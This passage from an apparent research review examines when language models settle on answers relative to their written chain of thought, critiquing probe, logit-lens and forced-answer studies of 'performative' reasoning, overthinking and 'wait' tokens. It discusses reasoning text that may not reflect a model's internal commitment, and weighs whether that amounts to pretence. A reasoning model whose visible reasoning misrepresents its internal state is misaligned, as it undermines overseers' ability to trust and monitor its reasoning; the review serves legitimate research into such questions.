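Cox and colleagues found much weaker results for the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than random pushes, even on anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models do more of the decisive computation in the transcript. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a preliminary study of another open-weight model, found a mismatch between reasoning and answer without any steering. The reasoning was often sound as far as it went, but the model had already chosen its answer and did not take the reasoning into account.

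### Measuring commitment at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared models' hidden states with their text at every step of the reasoning. They tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, including logic puzzles, mathematics and GPQA. They read the hidden states with the logit lens rather than a trained probe. This method takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final output stage to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers counted the model as committed at a step if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it.

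The two labels agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over models and benchmarks, but agreement varied widely. It was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a logic benchmark and 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task about paths through a network. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it ranged from 13% to 92% depending on the model.

The labels can disagree in either direction, so the other 38.1% of steps are not all cases where the model held the answer before writing it. On MMLU-Pro, the text tended to give the answer before the lens detected it. The program only looks for the correct answer, so it might count a transcript that merely lists the options as having reached it. The lens also tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model eventually gave, so when a model is wrong, its score does not reflect the answer it held.

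Li and colleagues checked the lens in several ways. A trained version of it, the tuned lens, gave the same result on at least 99.2% of steps. They also used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model describe it in words. Patchscopes agreed with the lens on about 75% of steps, and in nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the lens did not. The lens therefore seems more likely to miss an answer than to detect one that isn't there.

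In a third check, Li and colleagues removed the answer token's direction from the hidden states. The largest effect was on ProsQA, where 55% of one 32-billion-parameter model's answers switched between right and wrong. That test used only 20 questions, and they reported the result for whichever strength of intervention had the most effect. On GPQA, removing the direction changed few answers or none. The intervention may have stopped the model from writing the word without changing what it had concluded, since some of the damaged outputs repeated fragments of the answer and others cut it short, with "wumpu" for the invented word "wumpus".

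In one of Li and colleagues' mathematical examples, Qwen2.5-14B wrote an inequality ending in 16, which settled the problem, but the lens gave the answer 16 a probability of zero. The probability jumped to one at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum value was 16. This also suggests that the lens may sometimes detect the answer word rather than knowledge of the solution, a possibility the researchers accept.

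In its other main result, the study classes 58.0% of 168,302 mismatches between the text and the lens as "confabulated steps", in which the probability moves by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. Li and colleagues interpret these as text that a model keeps producing after it has settled on an answer. To rule out that the model was checking its work, which should sometimes lead to a revision, they examined 314 transcripts and found that the committed answer never changed during such steps. But the definition includes only steps at which the probability hardly moves, so a check that overturned the answer would have been classed as something else.

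Another of their results makes the 58.0% difficult to interpret. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from transcripts in which the lens was not two or more steps ahead of the text, which is hard to reconcile with the model settling its answer well before writing it. The tests that altered the transcripts are more convincing. Cutting a transcript at a confabulated step gave an accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step, and replacing the text of confabulated steps did not measurably change accuracy. These steps therefore seem to contribute little to the answer, whether or not the model had committed to it before writing them.

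Li and colleagues also report that written reasoning improves accuracy most where the text and the lens agree least (a correlation of −0.42). This negative correlation depends on ProsQA, a benchmark that models can hardly do without written reasoning. With ProsQA excluded, the correlation is +0.09.

### Forecasts that barely depend on the reasoning

A model can't recall the outcome of a future event, so it might need its reasoning more for forecasting than for factual questions. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using models that Eternis, a forecasting company, had trained to predict news events. Some of the researchers had also worked on Goodfire's experiment. Each prompt contained a question, such as where a court hearing would take place, and usually several news articles. The researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter model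 an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer immediately.

When forced to answer before reasoning, the model gave the same answer it most often gave after reasoning on 67% of the 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two further sets. Its stated confidence was nearly the same either way. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and repeated it in 72%.

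Reasoned runs also disagree with one another, so a match of only 67% does not rule out an answer fixed in advance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of runs that gave the most common answer was 66% when sampling was least random and 30% when it was most random. If the larger model is similar, an immediate answer predicts its usual forecast about as well as another full run of reasoning would.

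This may be because the forecasts depend mostly on whether the prompt contains the relevant facts. Sarfati and colleagues grouped the questions by how widely the model's forced answers were spread. Without reasoning, accuracy was 54% where the answers were concentrated on one candidate and 9% where they were most spread out. Reasoning added two to four percentage points in each group. Using this spread to decide when to skip the reasoning cut token use by 30–47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

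The researchers also removed the news articles one at a time, which moved the 8-billion-parameter model's stated probability by more than five points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. A probe's estimate of whether the forecast was correct followed the changes in stated probability much more closely than the text did (a rank correlation of 0.57 against 0.22). Each probability was an average of only three runs, so some of the shifts may be chance. The wording comparison measured word overlap, which can miss a small but important change, such as a different date. The model's reasoning mentioned the evidence far more consistently when the researchers had made up the articles. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it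 on 2.5%.

### Is the answer missing from the text, or did the reader miss it?

How far ahead of its text a model appears to be depends on who is reading the text. Goodfire trained its probe on thousands of transcripts labelled with the model's final answer, while its text reader had only cautious instructions. On an easy recall question, a reader allowed to solve the problem itself could assume that DeepSeek-R1 would reach the same answer, and usually be correct before the first word of reasoning. That would remove much of the gap between probe and reader on MMLU, even though the reader would have learned nothing from the transcript. The gap therefore measures how long the wording takes to show a preference, which can be long after an observer could have predicted the answer.

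Other researchers have compared probes with text classifiers that only weigh which words appear. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Before any reasoning, the probes predicted the decision only slightly better than a classifier that saw the prompt, which means that much of the apparent early decision was predictable from the prompt's wording. After the reasoning, the probes were much better than the text classifier.

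In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a model had to track which files were locked as it worked through a task. A probe and a word-based classifier identified the current state about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 0.79 and 0.77. A program that replayed the recorded actions one by one did better than either, so the information was in the text, but extracting it required following the steps.

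Li and colleagues asked three language models to classify 300 of their cases. The judges agreed with each other, but their majority verdict matched the lens-derived label only 24% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that text written after a model commits to an answer looks like normal reasoning. However, this was not a clean test of what someone can learn from the text alone, because the judges gave each transcript one label while the lens labelled individual steps, and the judges also saw a summary of the lens's readings.

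### Is the extra reasoning a performance?

Goodfire calls reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of an answer but its text does not show it. Goodfire's summary of the work says the term is not meant to accuse models of deception, although the word suggests pretence. A student who sees the answer to an exam question at once is not pretending if they still write out the steps because the teacher asked for them or because a first impression might be wrong.

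Both of the student's reasons could apply to the models. Goodfire's prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to analyse each question step by step before answering, and Cox and colleagues gave their models four worked examples to imitate. A model that follows such prompts will write out working whether or not it needs it. Checking can also improve accuracy. Goodfire observes that a model trained only for accuracy may benefit from continuing to reason when it is already confident, since its reward does not fall as it uses more tokens. If 95% confidence is well calibrated, one answer in 20 at that level is still wrong, and further reasoning might catch some of those errors.

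Some definitions of "performative" ignore these possibilities. *Drop the Act* (2026), which describes a training method to reduce such text, counts every step after the first correct forced answer as performative. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be correct at the first cut a quarter of the time, and all its later steps would then count as performative. The paper does treat timing separately from whether the written premises support the conclusion, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how long it continues after its result is available.

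*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues against assuming that a model has committed to an answer because the answer can be decoded early. It recommends also checking what the model answers at each point, whether that answer persists, and what happens when researchers intervene on it. Goodfire's forced answers provide the first of these checks. On MMLU, both the forced answers and the probes indicate that DeepSeek-R1 usually has its answer early, so the objection applies more strongly to studies that rely on a probe or lens alone.

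Models do not always settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measured the probability that models gave to their eventual answer after seeing between none and 90% of their own reasoning. For almost every model and training run, this probability rose as the models saw more of the text. If the reasoning were only for show, the probability should have been as high with part of the text as with all of it. These results are averages over all questions, so the answer may still have come first in some transcripts.

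A stronger case for pretence would need a statement in the transcript that misrepresents the model's state. One possible example is "I need to recall the term", written when the probe already favours option B. But that sentence would be accurate if the model had recognised B as the likely option without retrieving what the term means. The probe was trained to predict a letter, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Goodfire also found that transcripts with high confidence throughout contain about half as many changes of course, which is evidence against the idea that models display doubt whether or not they have any.

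## When answers form in arithmetic and competition mathematics

A question about the meaning of a term may need only one step of recall, but the sum 1 + (2 + (1 + 2)) needs three additions, and each after the first uses the previous result. Researchers can count the steps in such problems and check when a model has each intermediate value. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* with nine open-weight models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, none of which was a reasoning model in the current sense.

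### One arithmetic problem, step by step

A typical problem from their hardest group is

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?

The prompt included three solved examples in the same format, so the models wrote their solutions as ten short equations:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, C = 3, B = 2 + C, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

They got nearly every problem right. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each token and layer, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the training set. They counted a value as decodable from the first token at which some layer's probe was more than 90% accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results on this type of problem were:

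| Variable | Additions needed | Best probe accuracy while reading the problem | Equation in which the value became decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | C = 3 |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | B = 5 |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | A = 6 |

The probe could first decode each value within the equation that states it, usually a few tokens before the digit itself. Even when the model copied out "C = 1 + 2", the probe could not reliably decode 3.

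The accuracies in the third column fall as the number of steps grows in all five types of problem. When the problem gave a value outright, such as B = 2, the probe predicted it perfectly before the model wrote anything. Accuracy was between 36% and 51% for values one operation away, and between 17% and 23% for values two operations away. An accuracy near 18% probably means the probe detected nothing and defaulted to the most common digit, because six of the nine models had an accuracy of 17.8% or 17.9% on the same two-step value. So while reading, the models had partly done the first addition and had hardly begun the second. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, got further with the first addition but not the second, with an accuracy of 67% on a one-step value and 17.8% on the two-step value that depended on it.

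Like other linear probes, these could miss a value that the model had spread over several tokens. They may also detect only the next digit, but this matters less here than in other experiments because the main finding is that the probes failed at earlier positions.

Kudo and colleagues also tested which hidden states the answer depended on, using the two-step problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. They replaced hidden states with those from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the model then gave the other problem's answer. It often did when the replaced states were in the written solution, and seldom when they were in the problem statement. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the states at the written equation "B = 2 + 3" just before it. Replacing the states at the same equation in the problem statement made almost no difference. So Qwen2.5-7B seems not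 to have used the partial sum that the probe could sometimes detect while the model was reading the problem. In the other model families, that early computation had a weak effect.

The hidden states at a written digit contain the digit, so replacing them is partly like editing the text. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that these states mix several kinds of information. The result still supports their conclusion that later steps use the values written in earlier ones.

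The solved examples limit how far this conclusion extends. They led the models to write out every step, and a model that does so has no need to compute ahead. When the researchers replaced the three examples with 50 randomly generated ones, the timing did not change, but those examples also showed every step. Having a value also did not guarantee that the model would write it. When Llama 3.2 3B made a mistake, the probe had often found the correct value at an earlier token.

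A model can also have information about a solution before it has computed any of the values. In 2024, Ye and colleagues trained small models on synthetic word problems and found that the hidden states showed which quantities the solution would need before the model wrote them. According to Kudo and colleagues' description of the work, the models also kept track of which variables they had already computed. A model can work out that A depends on B and B on C without doing any arithmetic, so in mathematics, early signs of a plan are weak evidence that the model has the answer.

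### Probes for a correct answer

Competition problems have too many possible answers for this kind of probe, so researchers usually train probes to predict whether an answer is correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier of intermediate answers on transcripts from six open-weight reasoning models, which they split at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the answer in each piece right or wrong, and the classifier's input was the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of the piece. The problems came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems in five levels of difficulty), AIME (a harder American competition) and a set of logic questions.

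Zhang and colleagues report a calibration error below 0.1, meaning the classifier's scores differed from the actual success rates by less than 10 percentage points on average. Their full results include a few higher errors, up to 0.14, on MATH and AIME. A classifier trained on MATH did much worse on AIME, with an error of 0.28 for an 8-billion-parameter model, although there were only 30 test problems. A classifier can also be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. About 77% of that model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so a classifier that gave every answer a score of 0.77 would be almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that the classifier could make this distinction.

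The classifier also had some success before the answer appeared. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and about 69% halfway through, compared with a peak of 79%. These accuracies are hard to interpret because most answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be about 77% accurate. An easy problem would also raise the classifier's score, so the early signal does not show that the model already has the answer.

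Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to stop the reasoning at the first answer with a high enough score. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% without reducing accuracy. When they stopped after a fixed number of answers, accuracy was about five points lower for a similar number of tokens. All the savings came after the transcript had stated an answer, so they show that the model did unnecessary checking, but not that it knew the answer before writing it.

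In *Do Large Language Models Already Know the Answer Before They Finish Thinking?*, Ge, Liu and colleagues looked for the moment when the answer settles by splitting transcripts into paragraphs and comparing the latest answer in each with the correct one. Their "stability index" is the point after which the answer is correct in at least half of the remaining paragraphs. In a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the average score of a correctness probe rose from 0.113 in the paragraph before this point to 0.564 at it. The probability of the model's most likely next token barely changed, from 0.875 to 0.855.

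The jump follows largely from how the researchers set up the experiment. They trained the probe to separate paragraphs with a correct answer from those without one, then measured its output where the text changes from one kind to the other. The labels came from answers in the text, and the probe read the hidden state at the first token of each paragraph, so it could detect a correct answer at most about a paragraph before it appeared in the text. The averages also come from the same set of 500 problems that supplied the probe's training data, and only 264 of these had a stability index. In the others, the model never reached the right answer, reached it but did not keep to it, or produced too short a transcript.

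In a more informative comparison, on separate problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.983, against 0.716 for a classifier that used only token probabilities. The hidden states therefore contain more information than the token probabilities about whether the current answer is correct. Ge and colleagues also changed the hidden states along a direction associated with settled answers, by an amount that depended on the probe's score. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, this raised accuracy from 85% to 95%. The same procedure with a random direction reached 87.5%, or three fewer problems solved.

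### Predicting success from four tokens

Bulut's within-problem comparison suggested that the four-token classifier in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, which had an AUROC of 0.84, mostly detects difficulty. The design of the original experiment supports this interpretation. It used 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH and left out the middle difficulty level. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones.

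Easy problems made up 73% of the model's successes, and hard ones made up 82% of its failures. A predictor that knows only whether a problem is easy or hard would therefore rank a random success above a random failure with probability 0.73 × 0.82 ≈ 0.60. In another 36% of pairs, both problems come from the same group and the predictor has to guess, so its AUROC is about 0.60 + 0.36/2, or 0.77 before rounding. Most of the gap between chance and 0.84 can thus be closed without any information about the model's reasoning. Within the two groups, the classifier's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, and some of that performance above chance may reflect differences in difficulty inside each group.

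The experiment also stopped every output at 512 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model normally writes on a hard problem. Some failures may have been solutions cut off before they finished, in which case the classifier could succeed by predicting length.

### How much of the text follows the answer

Another approach is to find the answer in the transcript and measure how much text comes after it. Researchers use the term "overthinking" for continued reasoning that does not improve the answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to 2024 work in which reasoning models wrote tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems for very little gain. More recent measurements cover harder mathematics, but they use different definitions of when a model has reached the answer.

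Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, counted the tokens a model generated after it first reached its final answer. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, cut the transcript at every tenth of its length and let the model continue eight times from each cut. They looked for the earliest cut from which at least six or seven of the eight continuations were right. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, ended the reasoning at many points, sampled 16 answers at each, and found the earliest point with the highest accuracy.

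| Source | Point from which tokens count as surplus | Share of reasoning after it |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | The final answer has first appeared | 41–52% |
| Wang and Zhu | Most free continuations are right | 52–88% |
| Guan and colleagues | Accuracy after a cut first peaks | 57% on AIME, 79% on MATH |

The first row is the easiest to interpret because it concerns an answer that the model has reached. The models in that comparison, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters, reached the answer roughly halfway through the transcript. That is much later than on a recall question where a model has its answer before the first word.

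Neither of the other two measurements shows that the model had the answer much earlier, although both seem to. Wang and Zhu's method cuts the transcript and resamples the rest, so the model can still do all the remaining work after the cut. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B was right on 82% of MATH problems in a normal run. After a cut at 10% of the transcript, at least six of eight continuations were right on 70% of problems. The 70% would be unsurprising even if the first 10% of the transcript had contributed nothing, because a model that can solve a problem from scratch can usually also solve it from near the start.

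Averaged over many runs, continuations should succeed about as often as fresh attempts wherever the cut falls, because a run that someone stops and restarts is still an ordinary run. Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the tokens before the 10% cut with random ones, and the success rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but it could equally mean that the model did not need the text.

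Forced answers give a later estimate. At the same 10% cut, only 34% of the forced answers from Qwen3-32B were correct, and only 22% of those from GPT-OSS 120B, although the latter's continuations were right 92% of the time. Wang and Zhu argue that the models have the answer but cannot express it when interrupted. Their two examples suggest a simpler explanation, that the models were still partway through the calculation. One problem asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50, and the forced answer was 50. The other defined *f*(*x*) = 2ˣ and asked for the square root of *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(1)))). The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of *f*. The accuracy gap between forced answers and continuations shrank to under five percentage points by 70% of the transcript, as it should if the model was completing the calculation in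 the text.

Wang and Zhu's forced answers may still understate what the models could do, since each was limited to 64 tokens. Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens after each cut and told the models to reason step by step, so a model could solve the problem in its answer after its reasoning was cut off. Min and colleagues' results for one of the same models, Qwen3-30B, make this plausible. When told to skip its reasoning, it scored 91.8% on MATH, against 94.4% normally, and still used about half as many tokens as usual. On AIME 2024, its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 60%.

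Guan and colleagues' definition also raises their figure. If a model never gives a correct answer from any cut, its accuracy is zero throughout, so the "peak" is placed before the first word and the entire transcript counts as surplus. Including such failures makes sense if the goal is to save computing costs, but they don't show when an answer formed. Choosing the best point after the fact also favours lucky guesses, which may be why the apparent loss from reasoning past the peak was 17 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA but under two on MATH, where guessing rarely works.

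### Correct answers that do not last

A model that has reached a correct answer can still change it as it continues to write. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes transcripts that continue well past the first point from which the model answers correctly, and some of these then switch to a wrong answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measures these reversals on GPQA for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose from 41.4% with a budget of 2,000 tokens to 55.6% with 10,000, then fell to 53.1% with 16,000. At the largest budget, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right by 2.8 to 1. On AIME, changes from right to wrong began to outnumber the reverse at about 7,000 tokens.

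Such reversals make it risky to stop a model early. Min and colleagues tested a method that stops as soon as consecutive trial answers agree. On AIME 2024, it cut Qwen3-30B's token use by over 90%, but accuracy fell from 83.3% to zero. On MATH, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57%. Consecutive trial answers on hard mathematics can therefore agree and still be wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two trial answers are unlikely to agree by chance. The model was probably repeating an intermediate value or an early guess.

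Their own method waits until successive steps repeat earlier content, then checks that the trial answer is stable and high-confidence. It saved 26% of tokens on average without reducing accuracy. Roughly twice that share of the text follows the answer, and the difference gives some idea of how many extra tokens are generated because the method can't know in advance which answer will be final.

All these measurements are of open-weight models from 2025. The leading commercial models of 2026 solve far harder problems, but outside researchers have no comparable figures for them because their developers hide the raw transcripts.

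### Puzzles of increasing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the Apple paper behind the claim that machine reasoning is an illusion, also measured when correct solutions appear in the transcripts. It used four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A simulator checked the solutions in the transcripts as well as the final answers.

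On small puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to find a correct solution early and then explore wrong alternatives. On medium puzzles, it found the correct solution late, after many wrong attempts. On the largest, the models found no correct solution and often settled on an early mistake. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models were fundamentally limited in what they could do.

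The replies dispute the failures on large puzzles. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, so no model could have solved those cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection. Lawsen also estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for 15 disks would need over 300,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000.

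The token limit does not explain all the failures. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, when the list of moves would still have fitted easily. He suggests that they chose to stop, and cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would break off "to avoid making this too long". In a small trial, several models did very well on 15 disks when asked for a program that prints the moves. This shows that they knew the method, but they could have recalled the recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi, which is a standard textbook example, whereas listing 32,767 moves means carrying out each one in order.

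These objections mostly don't affect the result about timing on solvable puzzles. In the cases that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved, correct solutions came later as the puzzles grew. However, these answers are lists of moves rather than single numbers, and a model can hardly hold hundreds of moves in mind before writing them down, so late solutions were to be expected on the larger puzzles.

### Steps, search and early answers

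Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's answer before its reasoning began. Kudo and colleagues suggest that their own results may differ because many of Cox and colleagues' questions, such as those about sport, need only factual or common-sense knowledge. Cox and colleagues' probes did worst on logical deduction, the task closest to Kudo and colleagues' equations. Goodfire found a larger gap between the hidden states and the text on recall questions than on graduate-level science, which also fits this explanation.

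On this view, when an answer forms depends on how many steps have to happen in sequence. With no steps, the answer is available as soon as the model has read the question. With one addition, the models in Kudo and colleagues' experiment were partway to the answer, and with two they had almost none of it until they wrote the intermediate result. Wang and Zhu's results on MATH show the same pattern. The commitment point came 13% of the way through the transcript on the easiest level and 63% on the hardest, although this partly reflects how likely the models were to solve each problem.

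The number of steps in a solution doesn't determine how hard the problem is. Lawsen notes that the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but almost no thought about each one, whereas finding the shortest solution to a block-stacking puzzle requires searching among many possible moves. Competition problems are often more like the block-stacking puzzle. A transcript of 8,000 tokens might contain several failed approaches followed by a short calculation that works. The answer would then come late because the model took a long time to find the right approach.

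Guan and colleagues found that the share of text after the accuracy peak differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two runs of the same model on the same problem. Some of that variation is noise from estimating accuracy with 16 samples, but runs may also differ in how soon they find a good approach. If the length of the calculation alone decided when an answer formed, runs on the same problem should reach it at similar points.

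## Whether “wait”, “aha” and “I have it” mark real changes inside the model

Phrases such as "wait", "aha" and "I have it" are common in human writing about problem-solving, so a model may produce them because they fit the text, whatever is happening in its hidden states. Readers often use them to judge when the model found the right approach. They take "wait" or "that's wrong" to mean that the model has stopped favouring an answer, "aha" or "I see now" to mean that it has just found a better idea, and "I have it" or "this completes the proof" to mean that the result is established.

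### Doubt and insight in uncertain responses

Goodfire used its answer-predicting probes to study doubt and insight in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to flag only genuine changes of course, marked the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. Goodfire then separated the MMLU transcripts in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or higher from the rest. The table shows the number of changes of course per 100 steps.

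| Change of course | DeepSeek-R1, confident throughout | DeepSeek-R1, other | GPT-OSS, confident throughout | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Goodfire writes in the abstract that changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. The rates support a weaker claim, since changes of course are only about twice as frequent outside the confident group as inside it. For DeepSeek-R1, 59% of transcripts were outside that group. If a randomly picked step from a randomly picked transcript contains a change of course, the probability that the transcript is outside the group rises to about 76%.

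Some of that difference may come from how hard the questions are. A hard question can lower the probe's confidence and also give the model more to reconsider. Goodfire allowed for transcript length but did not compare repeated runs of the same question, a check Bulut applied to correctness probes.

Even if doubt in the text is a sign of an uncertain response, it may not show when the model's internal state changed. A phrase can date that change only if the hidden states shift close to it. Goodfire looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer, and checked whether changes of course in the text tended to come within ten steps of those jumps.

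The results were mixed. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere on MMLU, but not on GPQA. A change of course in the text hardly predicted a later jump on either benchmark. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-OSS. In its main discussion, changes of course come before the jumps, but according to an appendix, reconsiderations followed 59% of jumps on MMLU, against 35% of windows without one. The results also varied substantially with window length and threshold. In the Python question, the probe's reading and the text did change at about the same step, but other reversals may not work the same way.

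A model can also change its leading answer without writing "wait" or anything else. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that, unlike those that write transcripts, reason by repeatedly updating their hidden states without producing text. On 32% of questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently to another.

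A model's hidden states can reflect an error without this affecting its answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong results in chains of arithmetic given to models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A linear probe distinguished the corrupted chains from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98), but its score barely predicted which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer.

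### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to track the probability of the correct answer through each transcript and found the point where it rose most. They call a "wait" before this point a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A "recall" usually introduces a double-check. In a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, both kinds clustered around that point. The labels depend only on position, so they do not show that a "rethink" caused the rise that followed.

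The comparison with s1.1-32B is more informative. That model has the same base model as the DeepSeek-derived one but learned to reason from only about 1,000 example transcripts. It wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" before the rise, but a "wait" in the DeepSeek-derived model was about four times as likely to be followed by a large gain in probability. A model can apparently learn to write "wait" from a few examples without making the progress that tends to accompany it in other models, so the word is weaker evidence in some models than in others.

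The value of "wait" also varies within a transcript. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines one transcript with 17 prominent "waits". Two early ones helped correct the model's reading of an unfamiliar operator, while the twelfth reopened a settled step and led to about 700 fruitless tokens. Counting the word would treat all of them alike. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts phrases that signal a reversal, and "wait" makes up 87% of the matches. It uses these counts only to compare conditions, not to count real revisions.

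Hwang and colleagues also stopped models from using words associated with wrong answers, including "wait" and "alternatively". Average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in the DeepSeek-derived model and from 74.7% to 70.1% in QwQ-32B, but rose slightly in s1.1-32B. So the words seem to help the first two models. The test removed several words at once, including ordinary ones like "if", so it doesn't isolate the effect of "wait".

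### How often reconsideration changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model to find every candidate answer in 3,427 transcripts from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of competition mathematics. They defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

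These figures depend partly on how often the first answer was right. If a model's first answers are 80% correct, a gain of three points means it corrected a net 15% of its mistakes. The study also counts only changes made after the first complete answer, so a "wait" that catches a mistake before that point is treated as ordinary reasoning. The results therefore show that late checks seldom overturn an answer, but not that reversals in general have no effect.

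Kang and colleagues found a possible reason why models check their answers so much to so little effect. They trained two ordinary models on transcripts cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on six candidates instead of one improved final accuracy by about four points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. Transcripts full of checking had taught the models to solve problems better, and the models had also learned to check.

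d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy rather than changes of answer. They collected over a million transcripts while training small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o judged whether each transcript abandoned one strategy for another, and counted a shift only if the wording signalled it. It found shifts in 6.31% of transcripts. For the smallest model, transcripts with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, and the rest 16.44%.

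That comparison exaggerates the harm. About five in six of the smallest model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift. On mathematics, accuracy was 14% with a shift and 33% without, but the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8 when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. On crosswords, transcripts with a shift were more often right, though the difference was not statistically reliable in the same-problem comparison. The gap on mathematics may remain because the model is more likely to reconsider when an attempt is going badly. If so, a shift would be evidence that the attempt was in trouble, but not that the model had discovered something.

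The study also sets a stricter test for an "aha" moment. Every earlier training checkpoint must have mostly failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy, and at the current checkpoint, attempts with a change of strategy must succeed more often than attempts overall. Only 1.79% of samples passed. This test compares success rates across training, so it can't show whether anything sudden happened in the hidden states during a particular transcript. The evidence on a large reasoning model is also weak, because the paper gives the rate of strategy changes in DeepSeek-R1 as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

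When the researchers instead asked models to try again and added "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Wrong answers became right about twice as often as right answers became wrong. The words can therefore trigger useful reasoning even when the researchers add them, so the word itself might cause a change in the hidden states that follows a "wait".

### Altering one step at a time

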